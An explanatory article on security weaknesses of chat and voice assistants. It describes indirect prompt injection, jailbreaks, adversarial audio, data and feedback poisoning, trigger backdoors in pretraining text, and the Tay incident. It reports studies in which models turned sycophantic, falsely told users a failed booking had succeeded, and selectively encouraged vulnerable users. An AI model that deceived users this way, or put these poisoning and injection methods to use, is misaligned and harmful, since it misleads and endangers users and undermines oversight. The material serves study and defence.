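# How chat and voice products inherit the security weaknesses of machine learning

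## Why a chat or voice product inherits the weaknesses of its model

A chatbot is a program that holds a conversation in ordinary language, and a voice assistant does the same in speech. Both rely on machine learning, in which engineers fit a model to examples of text or sound instead of writing a rule for every reply. A model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Adversarial machine learning is the field that studies attacks on such models and defences against them. Much of its early work dealt with spam filters and image classifiers, but chatbots have the same weaknesses.

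A conversational product is a chatbot or voice assistant together with the instructions, filters, memory, search, tools and logs around its model. Much of that is ordinary software, and ordinary security practice applies to it. But to work out what a person meant, the product usually relies on a learned function, and its builders could not have written down what that function should do on every possible input.

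### One message, from microphone to log

Suppose someone asks a phone assistant whether the landlord has written back about the boiler. In the older design, which *Smart Home Personal Assistants* (Edu, Such and Suarez-Tangil, 2020) describes, the device handles only the wake word, the phrase that starts a recording. Everything after that goes to the provider's cloud, where a speech recogniser trained on recordings turns the sound into text. A second component, either a fixed mapping or a trained model, extracts the user's intent, and a small application called a skill carries it out.

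Newer products are built around a large language model. OpenAI's developer guide *Voice agents* describes three ways to connect speech to the model. A chained pipeline transcribes the speech, passes the transcript to a text model and converts the answer back into sound, so the developer can run a policy check on the transcript before the model replies. Alternatively, a single audio-language model takes in sound directly and answers in speech, using a trained component called an audio encoder to turn the incoming sound into lists of numbers. The newest arrangement pairs a live model, which listens and speaks at the same time, with a separate backend that handles the reasoning and the tools. The choice affects security because a checker in the chained pipeline can examine the same words that the model will receive, but there may be no such text to check with an audio-language model.

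However the question arrives, the product next assembles the context, which is all the text or audio the model receives for one reply. The developer's system prompt, which is plain prose written by a person and not a product of training, goes in first. Then come the earlier turns of the conversation, any stored facts from memory, and any retrieved material (here, the landlord's recent emails). Memory and the search index are databases, but a learned model often ranks the search results and selects what to store. Amazon says its rebuilt assistant, Alexa+, recalls facts users ask it to remember and also infers preferences by matching patterns.

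The model then produces its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. That output may be a reply or a request to run a tool, such as a search of the mailbox. The tool is ordinary code, but the model chooses which tool to run and writes the inputs, so a wrong output can lead directly to a wrong action. In an example of tool use from Amazon, a single request leads Alexa+ to book a restaurant table and then text a friend about it.

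Filters check what goes into a model or what comes out. Some are lists of banned words, but Ye and Li's *Chatbot Security and Privacy in the Age of Personal Assistants* points out that a hateful message need not contain a swear word. Developers therefore often use a classifier, which is itself a trained model. The paper describes one team that asked crowdworkers to break such a classifier, then retrained it on the messages that had got through.

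Finally, a learned speech synthesiser reads the answer aloud and a log stores the exchange. The provider may later use that log to train the model. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* (March 2026 version) states that ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations unless they opt out. So what one person types can alter the model that other people use later.

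### What training does, and what it leaves open

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists the stages: preparing data, pre-training, post-training, then evaluation and improvement after release. In pre-training the model receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program scores the result with a loss:

L(θ) = −Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

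Here θ stands for the parameters and xₜ for the actual next token. The loss is small when the model gives the real text a high probability. The program calculates how the loss changes with each parameter, adjusts every parameter slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Post-training applies much the same procedure to examples of good replies, and preference tuning then raises the probability of replies that people rated well. The result is a function that does well, on average, on text like its training text, but the formula doesn't account for an attacker.

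A model's behaviour comes from its training data. Training lowers the loss on every passage in that data without checking whether the passage is true or who put it there, so anyone who can add passages can teach the model something. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens of training text. Developers gather that text from all over the web, and nobody reads all of it. An attacker needs to control only a few of the sources to plant passages in the training data, which is called data poisoning. If a product keeps learning from its users, they can poison its data themselves, as happened with Microsoft's chatbot Tay.

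Training also leaves the function almost unconstrained on unusual inputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible messages of twenty tokens, compared with something like 10¹³ tokens of training text. The function returns an answer for every one of those messages, though nearly all of them are unlike any training example. Most are gibberish that no ordinary user would type, but an attacker might.

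A model's parameters can also retain parts of its training data. Lowering the loss on a passage means raising the probability of that exact passage. If the passage contains a phone number, general knowledge of English does not help to predict the digits, so the loss on them falls only if the parameters store them in some form, which is called memorisation. A model also tends to assign higher probability to text from its training set than to comparable text from elsewhere, which makes it possible to infer whether a given record was in the training data (membership inference).

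Information also leaks out of the model, because each answer reveals a little about the function that produced it. Someone who sends many questions and keeps the replies has a table of inputs and outputs, the kind of data used to train models. Model extraction means recovering a model's parameters or behaviour from such a table. One way to do this is distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another.

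A further weakness, specific to language models, is that instructions and data share one input. The system prompt, the user's question and the landlord's email differ in their position and in the markers around them, but the model receives them as one sequence of tokens and processes them all with the same function. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Database engineers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately, but a language model has no second channel. If an attacker hides a line such as "forward the mailbox to this address" in the landlord's email, the model may treat it as an instruction. Hiding instructions in outside content in this way is called indirect prompt injection.

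Finally, the amount of computation varies with the input. A model that generates one token at a time takes longer to produce a long reply than a short one. The timing, size and cost of an exchange therefore reveal information about its content, which makes them a side channel. An attacker can also look for inputs that require the most computation, in order to slow the service or run up its owner's bill. The NIST taxonomy lists these as energy-latency attacks.

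### Adversarial examples in one second of sound

The trouble with unusual inputs has an exact form, and for simple models anyone can calculate it by hand. Let f be a model, x an input and t an output that the attacker has chosen. An adversarial example is an altered input x + η such that

f(x + η) = t, with |ηᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

where η is the change, i runs over the numbers that make up the input (pixels in a picture, samples in a recording), and ε, epsilon, is the most that any one of them may move.

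An adversarial example must also have the same correct answer as the original input, though this requirement often goes unstated. If somebody redraws a 3 until it is a 7, a model that calls it a 7 is correct. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) makes this precise for linear classifiers. Adversarial examples exist when an input is further from the true boundary between two classes than from the boundary the model has learned, because an attacker can then move the input across the learned boundary without crossing the true one.

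How small can ε be? Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, worked out the linear case. A linear model multiplies each input number xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds up the products to get a score. To raise the score as far as the limit allows, the attacker adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative. Every change then pushes the same way, and the score grows by

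ε × m × n

where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. The limit on each change does not depend on n. The total effect does.

At a common sampling rate for speech recognition, one second of sound is 16,000 samples, each a number between −1 and 1. A linear detector for one spoken command might have weights of average size 0.01. Shifting each sample by 0.01 (one per cent of the largest possible value) in the direction that raises the score would raise it by 0.01 × 0.01 × 16,000 = 1.6. If the detector converts scores into probabilities with the standard logistic curve, that is enough to move the probability from 31 per cent (probably not the command) to 69 per cent (probably the command). With weights of the same size, two seconds of sound would allow an increase of 3.2.

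Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If each sample goes up or down by 0.01 on a coin toss, the changes mostly cancel, and the score typically changes by about 0.013, because the formula now uses the square root of 16,000 instead of 16,000. So a detector that works well in a noisy kitchen may fail against a deliberate disturbance no louder than the kitchen, and testing it with more random noise will not reveal the problem. Training with random noise does not help much either. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on randomly disturbed images of handwritten digits, and the networks still misclassified between 86 and 90 per cent of adversarial examples.

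Those networks were not linear, and neither are the models in today's products. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are close enough to linear for the recipe to work, because designers favour nearly linear components to make training easier. They tested this by replacing the weights in the recipe with the gradient, the local slope of the loss. They set ε to a quarter of the range from black to white, which visibly changes the images but leaves the digits easy to read. One network misclassified 89.4 per cent of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent.

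It is less clear whether near-linearity is the real cause. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), a survey, lists it as one of three kinds of explanation and reports no consensus. Vassilev and colleagues mention a different explanation, that image models rely on features that do not match human perception. The arithmetic above is certain only for linear models, but it does show why an input made of thousands of numbers gives an attacker so many options. Researchers have since made real recordings that a speech recogniser transcribes as words of the attacker's choice.

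Text fits the definition less neatly because words can't be changed by tiny numerical amounts. An attacker instead searches for tokens to swap or add. To get a message past a filter to a human reader, the attacker has to preserve its meaning. An attacker typing to a chatbot doesn't have that restriction and can use any string that makes it reply with what the developer meant to withhold. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack in which a chatbot refused a request that spelled out a forbidden term but complied when the term appeared as a picture made of keyboard characters. The safety training had presumably covered only the plain spelling.

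### Attacks that carry over from one model to another

The calculation above needs the model's weights, which makes it a white-box attack, but the companies behind the largest chatbots mostly keep their weights secret. Attackers can get around this through transfer, which means computing the altered input on a model they can download or train themselves and then trying it on the target.

The linear detector shows why this can work. Suppose a second detector also has weights of size 0.01, and that a share p of them have the same sign as the corresponding weights in the first. A change computed on the first detector moves the second one's score by

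ε × m × n × (2p − 1)

If 60 per cent of the signs agree, only slightly better than chance, the shift is 0.32. That is a fifth of the full effect but still about 25 times the shift from random noise. Vassilev and colleagues report that several studies found roughly this kind of overlap in real networks, where different models learn intersecting boundaries.

Even so, transfer is not dependable. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that found it nearly impossible to predict whether a particular example will fool an unseen model. This is a serious obstacle for an attacker who gets one try, but only a nuisance for one who can retry freely.

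Researchers have also used open models to search for text that can attack a model, and have seen the same text work on commercial chatbots. Vassilev and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that most defences have been tested but not proven to work, so new techniques may get past them. That remains the safest general statement in 2026.

### The NIST taxonomy and the limits of defence

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks on generative models mainly by what the attacker is after, and their index has five headings.

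| Heading | What it covers | In a conversational product |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Making the system produce output that serves the attacker | A planted document leads the assistant to give a false summary |
| Availability | Denying other people timely use of the system | Inputs that force very long computations |
| Privacy | Obtaining restricted information | Training text, the system prompt or a user's email leaks out |
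| Misuse | Getting round the owner's restrictions on output | A "jailbreak" prompt elicits a reply that the developer had blocked |
| Supply chain | Entering through outside data, models or code | A downloaded model carries hidden behaviour |

The last row names a route of attack, while the others name an attacker's goals. Those goals overlap in the techniques they use. Prompt injection appears under integrity, availability, privacy and misuse because it can serve any of them. Misuse was added as a heading for generative models, since an attacker can get forbidden answers out of them but not out of a spam filter.

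The taxonomy also sorts attackers by what they can control, which is often more useful for assessing a product. An ordinary user can send queries. A stranger who owns a web page can change a resource that the model will later take in, without opening the product. Someone who publishes text on the web may control a small part of the training data, and someone with the weights of an open model can alter the model itself.

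Vassilev and colleagues are pessimistic about defences, for several reasons. Modern cryptographic algorithms often come with a proof that they are secure under stated conditions, but no comparable proof exists for the learning algorithms in wide use. Researchers have proposed many defences against adversarial examples, and other researchers have broken them, including thirteen in a single paper. Detecting that an input is adversarial is as hard as classifying it correctly despite the alteration, so putting a detector in front of the model doesn't make the problem easier.

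The result most relevant to chatbots is that if a model has any probability, however small, of behaving in some undesired way, then some prompt exists that will trigger the behaviour. Preference tuning generally makes bad replies less likely but not impossible, so this result implies that a tuned model stays open to attack. However, the triggering prompt might be very long or very hard to find. Vassilev and colleagues say that testing before release is still worth doing, because it can make an attack take more effort than many attackers are able or willing to make.

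Making a model more robust may also make it less accurate. The best-supported defence, adversarial training, adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data, and Vassilev and colleagues report that it usually makes a model somewhat worse on clean inputs. They write that it "may not be possible" to maximise both qualities at once. In a set of slides, Vassilev calls it impossible. The softer wording seems better, because there are exceptions. In the digit experiments of Goodfellow and colleagues, adversarial training cut the error on adversarial examples from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent, and adversarial training of the same kind of network slightly improved accuracy on clean digits. But recognising handwritten digits is an easy task, and there is no reason to expect the same result from a model that has to converse about everything.

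### Why wrapping and fine-tuning leave the weaknesses in place

A company that builds on an existing model usually adds a system prompt and some filters, and it may fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on examples from the company's own business. These measures can make attacks harder, but the model is still a learned function with the same kinds of weaknesses. The system prompt is more text in the same context as the attacker's text. A learned filter can also fail on unusual inputs, so the attacker must find a message that gets past two learned functions instead of one. This requires more searching of the same kind.

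Fine-tuning does alter the parameters, but it starts from the existing ones and may not move them far. In the linear example, if fine-tuning left 95 per cent of the signs unchanged, an attack computed on the original model would keep 90 per cent of its effect.

Arakelyan and colleagues measured something close to this on image classifiers. They fine-tuned 352 models from 21 families of public "backbones", the pre-trained networks on which the classifiers are built, using four datasets and four fine-tuning methods. They then compared about 20,000 combinations of attacker and target. One attack used only the public backbone and no information about how the target had been fine-tuned. It altered a picture to push the backbone's internal representation away from that of the original. This did better than a strong attack that queried the target directly, and came close to attacks with full access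 to the target. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (Silva, Becattini and Seidenari, 2025) reports attacks on widely shared vision models that disrupted tasks as different as captioning pictures and estimating depth.

*From Pretrain to Pain* (2025), a study of video models, provides evidence on the other side. It shows mathematically that fine-tuning and added components change the model's gradients, so an attack computed on the base model is no longer the best one against the adapted model and becomes weaker. How much weaker depends on how much the adaptation changed. All three studies deal with pictures or video, so their numbers should not be applied to chatbots. Still, a chatbot developer who has fine-tuned a model has no reason to assume, without evidence, that its old weaknesses are gone.

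This matters more because many products share a few models. Pre-training is expensive, and Vassilev and colleagues describe a common pattern in which a small number of base models support a wide range of applications. For example, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says that Alexa+ sends each request to whichever model suits the task, including Amazon's Nova and Anthropic's Claude. AWS puts the number of Alexa devices at over 600 million, counting all of them and not just those with Alexa+. Developers elsewhere can build on the same models, so a flaw in one model can surface in unrelated products. A fix to the model can spread the same way, but only to products that adopt the new version. Routing can also make an attack harder, since the attacker cannot always be sure which model will answer.

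### What the conversation adds

A chat product accepts whatever a stranger types, in any language and often at great length, whereas a model that scores loan applications receives a form with fixed fields, and the bank decides who fills it in. The company behind the chat product cannot restrict the input much without making the product worse, so users can easily paste in improbable strings that training never covered.

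An attacker can also keep trying, using each refusal or partial answer to adjust the next message. Vassilev and colleagues note that recent black-box attacks on classifiers, made without access to the parameters, typically need fewer than a thousand queries. That figure may not hold for chatbots, but a thousand messages is plausible for a service that people use all day. Rate limits slow the attacker down, but someone with several accounts can get around them.

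OpenAI tells users that if they rate a reply with the feedback buttons, the whole conversation around it may go into training, even if they have otherwise opted out. Anthropic stores the entire related conversation when someone clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, according to its *Is my data used for model training*. Developers have good reason to want ratings, which give them information that the transcript alone does not. But ratings also give anonymous users a small influence over what the model learns next.

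Conversation also leads people to trust the product. Ye and Li observed that people perceive chatbots as almost human and may therefore disclose more to them, and Edu and colleagues made a similar point about assistants with a name and a gender. People also believe what the voice tells them. In a study of 156 users that Ye and Li recount, 78 per cent did not check the device's indicator light to see whether an application had closed, so a malicious application could say goodbye and go on recording.

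## Tay and the feedback button: users who mislead a learning chatbot

Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and took it offline within 24 hours. Tay was an experimental chatbot that imitated a young American woman. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* quotes the promise on its website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". Within hours, Tay was posting racist and sexist messages. According to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, it parroted such remarks at first and later produced its own.

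A Microsoft spokesperson blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills". That Friday, Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research arm, apologized in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016). He wrote that the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack", as quoted in The Johns Hopkins News-Letter's *Microsoft creates human-like chatbot* (2016). Microsoft never publicly identified the flaw. On 30 March, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online during a test, and the bot posted about drugs before the company shut it down again, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*.

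### Was Tay poisoned?

The public record only partly supports the frequent use of Tay as an example of data poisoning. Some of its tweets required no learning. If a user wrote "repeat after me", Tay would post whatever came next, as The Johns Hopkins News-Letter reports. That is an ordinary design mistake, and an engineer can fix it by removing the function.

The tweets that Tay composed itself are harder to explain. Tay may only have been responding to abusive messages within the same conversation, in which case the model did not change and its replies to other users would not have been affected. Alternatively, Microsoft's system may have trained on what users wrote, or stored it, and then reused it with other people, which alone would be poisoning in the strict sense. The website's slogan suggests this second explanation, but the "more personalized" experience it advertised might mean only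 that Tay remembered details about each user.

*A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots* (Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues, 2023) describes Tay as a bot that learned from its conversations and was the victim of a poisoning attack. The paper also notes that little technical information came out. Its interpretation is plausible but remains an inference.

### Injecting abuse through conversation

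Weeks and colleagues tested whether such an attack works. They studied dialogue-based learning, in which developers periodically fine-tune a chatbot on its recent conversations. Developers usually train the bot to imitate only the users' lines, because training it on its own lines would reinforce its mistakes. An attacker can exploit this by answering a harmless remark with an insult, which then becomes an example for the next version of the bot to imitate.

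The experiment used two small chatbots. The researchers had fine-tuned DD-BART, a language model with 140 million parameters, on everyday English dialogues. Facebook's BlenderBot had 400 million parameters and had been trained on conversations chosen for qualities such as empathy. Other chatbots played the users. DD-BART and BlenderBot each had 24,000 ten-turn conversations, and the researchers injected abuse into between 1 and 40 per cent of them before retraining. They either drew the insults at random from a dataset or generated them with a general language model or a chatbot they had trained on toxic Reddit comments. The Reddit-trained chatbot usually did the most damage, probably because its insults fitted the conversation.

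The table gives the percentage of replies that were toxic after retraining, with that chatbot as the attacker.

| Conversations with injected abuse | DD-BART, harmless input | DD-BART, abusive input | BlenderBot, harmless input | BlenderBot, abusive input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.58 |
| 1% | 0.12 | 9.58 | 0.20 | 4.64 |
| 10% | 3.42 | 37.80 | 2.66 | 24.38 |
| 30% | 21.98 | 60.52 | 7.60 | 40.06 |

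At an injection rate of 1 per cent, polite users would hardly have noticed the poisoning, but DD-BART gave rude users a toxic reply almost a tenth of the time. A lightly poisoned bot therefore looks much like an unpoisoned one that reacts badly to provocation, which is one reason why we can't tell from Tay's tweets alone what happened to it. The true rates were probably somewhat higher, because the classifier used to count toxic replies had been tuned to avoid false alarms and missed about a third of toxic text in testing.

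The researchers also planted a backdoor, poisoned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. The attacker made a harmless remark containing a trigger word, let the bot answer, then followed with abuse. With 10 per cent of conversations poisoned, DD-BART gave toxic replies to 75 per cent of inputs that contained the trigger and 1.3 per cent of those that did not. BlenderBot at first gave toxic replies to only 2 per cent of inputs with the trigger, even with 30 per cent of conversations poisoned. The figure rose to 99.5 per cent when the attacker switched to more repetitive insults, though repetition is also the easiest thing for a developer to search for.

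Filters worked well against an attacker who ignored them. The best defence removed toxic examples before training and also screened the bot's replies afterwards. At an injection rate of 30 per cent, it cut DD-BART's toxic replies to abusive input from 60.5 to 5.4 per cent. The attacker then swapped words for synonyms until a publicly available toxicity classifier no longer flagged the insults. The developer's filter was a different model, but the altered insults often got past it too. Toxic replies to abusive input rose to 18.2 per cent with both filters and to 36.7 per cent with the training filter alone. In the backdoor attack on BlenderBot, however, few of the altered insults got past the filter, and toxic replies to the trigger stayed below 4 per cent under every defence.

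These bots are now of historical interest, and all their users were software. Weeks and colleagues also left out the measures that a real service might take against fake accounts, so their percentages shouldn't be applied to a current product. The weakness of filters is a more lasting problem. Some of the same researchers returned to it in *Optimus* (Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues, 2025), which assumes that the filter will miss a lot. Their system replaces each flagged reply with a kinder one, fine-tunes the chatbot on the result, and then trains it to prefer the replacement to the original. They report that this reduced toxicity even when the filter's ability to find one category of abuse had fallen by up to 85 per cent. The preference training uses comparisons between two replies, so it can also affect abuse that the filter missed.

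### Why a thumbs-up is training data

That last step is a form of preference tuning, which is also how a rating can change a model. Users who press a feedback button are judging what the chatbot wrote, rather than giving it text to imitate as they do in dialogue-based learning.

Each rating gives the provider a record with three parts: the prompt x, the reply y and the rating f, which is +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down. Training then keeps track of

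r = log [ π(y | x) / π_old(y | x) ]

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives reply y to prompt x, and π_old is the same probability before tuning began. If r is positive, the reply has become more likely. One method designed for single ratings, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), lowers the loss

1 − σ( f × β × (r − z₀) )

Here σ is the logistic curve, β controls how strongly the model responds, and z₀ measures how far the model as a whole has moved from the old one. The loss falls when r rises for a reply with a thumbs-up or drops for a reply with a thumbs-down. *Optimus* uses another method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which requires pairs of replies to the same prompt and pushes r for the preferred reply above r for the rejected one. Both formulas give a malicious rating the same weight as an honest one.

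### GPT-4o in April 2025

Ratings can teach a model bad behaviour even if everyone gives them in good faith. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

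OpenAI's training scores each reply with several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI said that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account, said more simply that the update gave too much weight to short-term feedback. OpenAI called the fuller explanation an early assessment and reported no test with the thumbs signal removed, so it isn't clear how much the button contributed.

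The checks before release had a related weakness. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users and looked at their ratings, usage and choices between replies. But if flattery gets a thumbs-up in training, it will probably get one in the trial too. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because the trial users liked it. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher whose comments appear in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought using thumbs-up data at all was risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

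*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes repeatedly tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket but the booking tool failed. Users who heard about the error tended to give bad ratings, and the model learned to tell them that the booking had gone through. In another setting, users talked about problems such as substance abuse, and only 2 per cent rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. The researchers had written hints of gullibility into the users' backgrounds, so real people might be harder to pick out. Even so, an average over all users could easily miss behaviour that affects one person in fifty.

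### Rewarding a false answer

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studies what a malicious user could do with the same button. The attacker controls only prompts and ratings, so they can't submit a false statement as a training example and must first get the model to write it. They ask the model to pick at random between a true statement and a false one, and reward the false one when it comes up. In a stronger version, the attacker adds the question that other people might later ask, so that training links the rewarded answer to that question.

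It may seem simpler to tell the model to repeat the falsehood, as users did with Tay. But a reply that is already certain cannot become more likely, so a thumbs-up for it teaches the model almost nothing. A reply that never appears is no use either, because the attacker has nothing to reward. Hillel and colleagues make this argument in words, and the arithmetic is short if there are only two possible replies. Say the model gives the false one with probability p. The attacker can then reward it in a share p of attempts. If the logistic curve turns the model's preference score into p, the slope of log p with respect to that score is 1 − p, so each reward has less effect as p approaches 1. The average effect of an attempt is proportional to

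p × (1 − p)

This is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25. At p = 0.02 or p = 0.98 it is about 0.02, less than a tenth as much.

Models come reasonably close to the ideal when asked to choose at random. GPT-5 gave the false statement 43 per cent of the time, and two open models with 7 billion parameters each, Qwen 2.5 and Zephyr, gave it 47 and 68 per cent. Hillel and colleagues only checked that GPT-5 would go along with the request, and did not train it.

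For the main experiment, the researchers tuned Zephyr with KTO on 2,000 rated replies, 200 of them poisoned and the rest from a public dataset of ordinary preferences. The false claim was that an invented animal, the wag, exists. Before and after the attack, they asked the model which of two statements about the wag was correct, without mentioning a random choice. It picked the false statement 5 per cent of the time before the attack and 51 per cent after it, or 65 per cent if the attacker had added the question. An attacker who could write the training examples directly reached 97 per cent. The model's score on a general knowledge test stayed at around 60 per cent, so a developer who watched only that score would have noticed little.

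The second target was false financial news, such as an invented fall in the stock market. The untouched model chose the false headline 34 per cent of the time, and this rose to 73 per cent with 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones. The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share, and Hillel and colleagues point to a similar finding for documents planted in training text. They suggest that the poisoned examples all push the model in one direction, while ordinary feedback pushes it in many unrelated directions and so doesn't cancel them. Similarly, in the sound example, small aligned changes added up while random noise did not.

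### How far the result reaches

The threat could be much smaller in a real product than these figures suggest. The test of invented facts offered two answers, so a model with no preference would choose the false one half the time. A rise from 5 to 51 per cent therefore means the model lost its preference for the true answer, and 65 per cent is only a mild preference for the false one.

Most people ask a chatbot open questions, and the attack mostly failed to make the model repeat invented facts and false news in free answers. When the datasets had 1,000 to 5,000 examples, up to 40 per cent of them poisoned, the model went back to what it had learned before. In a preliminary test with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, the false material appeared in 16 per cent of answers. A single attacker probably couldn't supply half of a large provider's feedback.

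Insecure code was an exception. After training with 200 poisoned examples among 2,000, the model left out a standard check on a website's identity in 60 per cent of its free solutions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to teach it a new fact. If that is right, attackers are more likely to succeed in giving a model bad habits than in teaching it about invented animals. A programmer might not notice one missing check.

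The training method also made a large difference. With DPO in place of KTO, the false choice appeared 11 per cent of the time in the multiple-choice test and 5 per cent of the time in free answers. Hillel and colleagues call these effects comparable to those under KTO, but 11 per cent is far below 51 or 65. The result instead suggests that the attack may depend heavily on how a provider uses its ratings.

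The researchers also didn't attack a deployed product. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on a dataset they had assembled to resemble user feedback. A commercial provider may discard many ratings or combine them with other signals, as OpenAI does, and its models are usually much larger. The experiment doesn't show whether a larger model would retain its facts better or learn a false one from fewer examples.

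### What a provider can do

Developers could filter the feedback before training on it. A search for repeated patterns should find crude attacks, such as many requests for a random choice between two fixed sentences, but Hillel and colleagues varied the wording and their attack still worked. Filtering by content is harder because a toxicity classifier would not flag a false sentence about interest rates. Williams and colleagues used language models as judges to remove harmful conversations from training. This helped in some settings, but in others the model learned subtler manipulation instead. Mixing in safety training barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved scores on safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence.

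Capping each account's influence deals more directly with the number of poisoned examples. If an account could contribute at most five ratings to each round of training, the 100 examples in the false-news experiment would require 20 accounts. That would take the attacker more effort, and 20 accounts rewarding the same odd claim are easier to spot than a few stray ratings. But 20 accounts is still a small number, and Tay's abusers were already a group. Neither Weeks nor Hillel and their colleagues measured the effect of a cap. A cap would not have helped with GPT-4o, because no single user caused the problem there.

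Providers can also wait before they retrain. Tay went wrong within hours, whereas a company that collects ratings for several weeks has time to inspect them and test the new model before release. The delay helps only if the tests cover what the attacker changed, and nobody can test for every false statement an attacker might choose. Keeping the previous version ready also helps, as OpenAI showed when it quickly returned to the older GPT-4o. However, millions of people could see that GPT-4o had started to flatter them, while a false answer to one rare question could stay in a model for a long time before anyone complained.

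After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would revise how it collects and uses feedback to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. It also promised tests for sycophancy, a trial phase for volunteers, and a review process in which bad behaviour can block a release even if user trials look good. These are sensible fixes for ratings that are honest but misleading, but OpenAI doesn't discuss users who rate in bad faith in either of its two accounts. Hillel and colleagues say they have contacted major providers about their attack.

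## Backdoors planted in web text before training

Because most pre-training text comes from the web, an attacker can plant a backdoor in a chatbot without using a feedback button or even having an account. The attacker publishes documents in which a trigger, such as a nonsense word or a kind of file path, appears together with some behaviour. A model trained on those documents may learn to link the two. Poisoned pages can also mislead an assistant that fetches them to answer a question, but a backdoor is stored in the model's parameters, so deleting the pages after training does not remove it.

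### How training links a trigger to a behaviour

Consider documents that begin as ordinary prose, then contain a made-up word, then turn into gibberish. The loss on such a document includes this part:

−log p_θ(gibberish | prose, trigger)

Training could lower the loss on the poisoned documents by making gibberish more likely everywhere, but that would raise the loss on the rest of the corpus, where prose nearly always leads to more prose. Training therefore favours making gibberish more likely only after the made-up trigger word, which barely raises the loss elsewhere because the word appears only in the poisoned documents. The clean text does not weaken the link between the trigger and the gibberish, but it keeps the gibberish from spreading to inputs without the trigger, which makes the backdoor harder to notice.

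A paper on classifiers of molecules, *Rethinking Molecular Graph Backdoors under Chemistry-aware Admission* (2026), gives a simple limit on how much a backdoor has to show. If R is the error rate on ordinary inputs, then

R(backdoored) ≤ R(original) + P(trigger present and attacker's answer wrong)

If the trigger appears by chance in one in a million ordinary messages, the backdoor adds at most one error per million messages, which no normal accuracy test would detect. This limit assumes that the backdoor reacts only to the trigger, but real backdoors sometimes react to similar phrases too.

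### Gibberish from 250 documents

In earlier experiments, the attacker usually controlled a fixed percentage of the training text, such as 0.1 per cent. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) fixed the number of poisoned documents instead. The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models), Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

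The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found most efficient for a given amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice as much text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each of these eight training sets at random positions and trained three models for each combination, 72 in total. Each poisoned document was a piece of a real one, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens.

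The researchers measured success by having the models continue real passages with and without the trigger and comparing the perplexity of the results. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token. At a perplexity of 20, text is about as hard to predict as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant visibly degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase was more than 200 at the end of training for models of every size, but the attack failed with 100.

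The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000. The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, which makes the poisoned share

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016

or 0.00016 per cent, about one token in 620,000. For the 600-million-parameter model on its standard 12 billion tokens, the share was 0.0035 per cent. That is more than 20 times as much, yet the attack worked about equally well on both.

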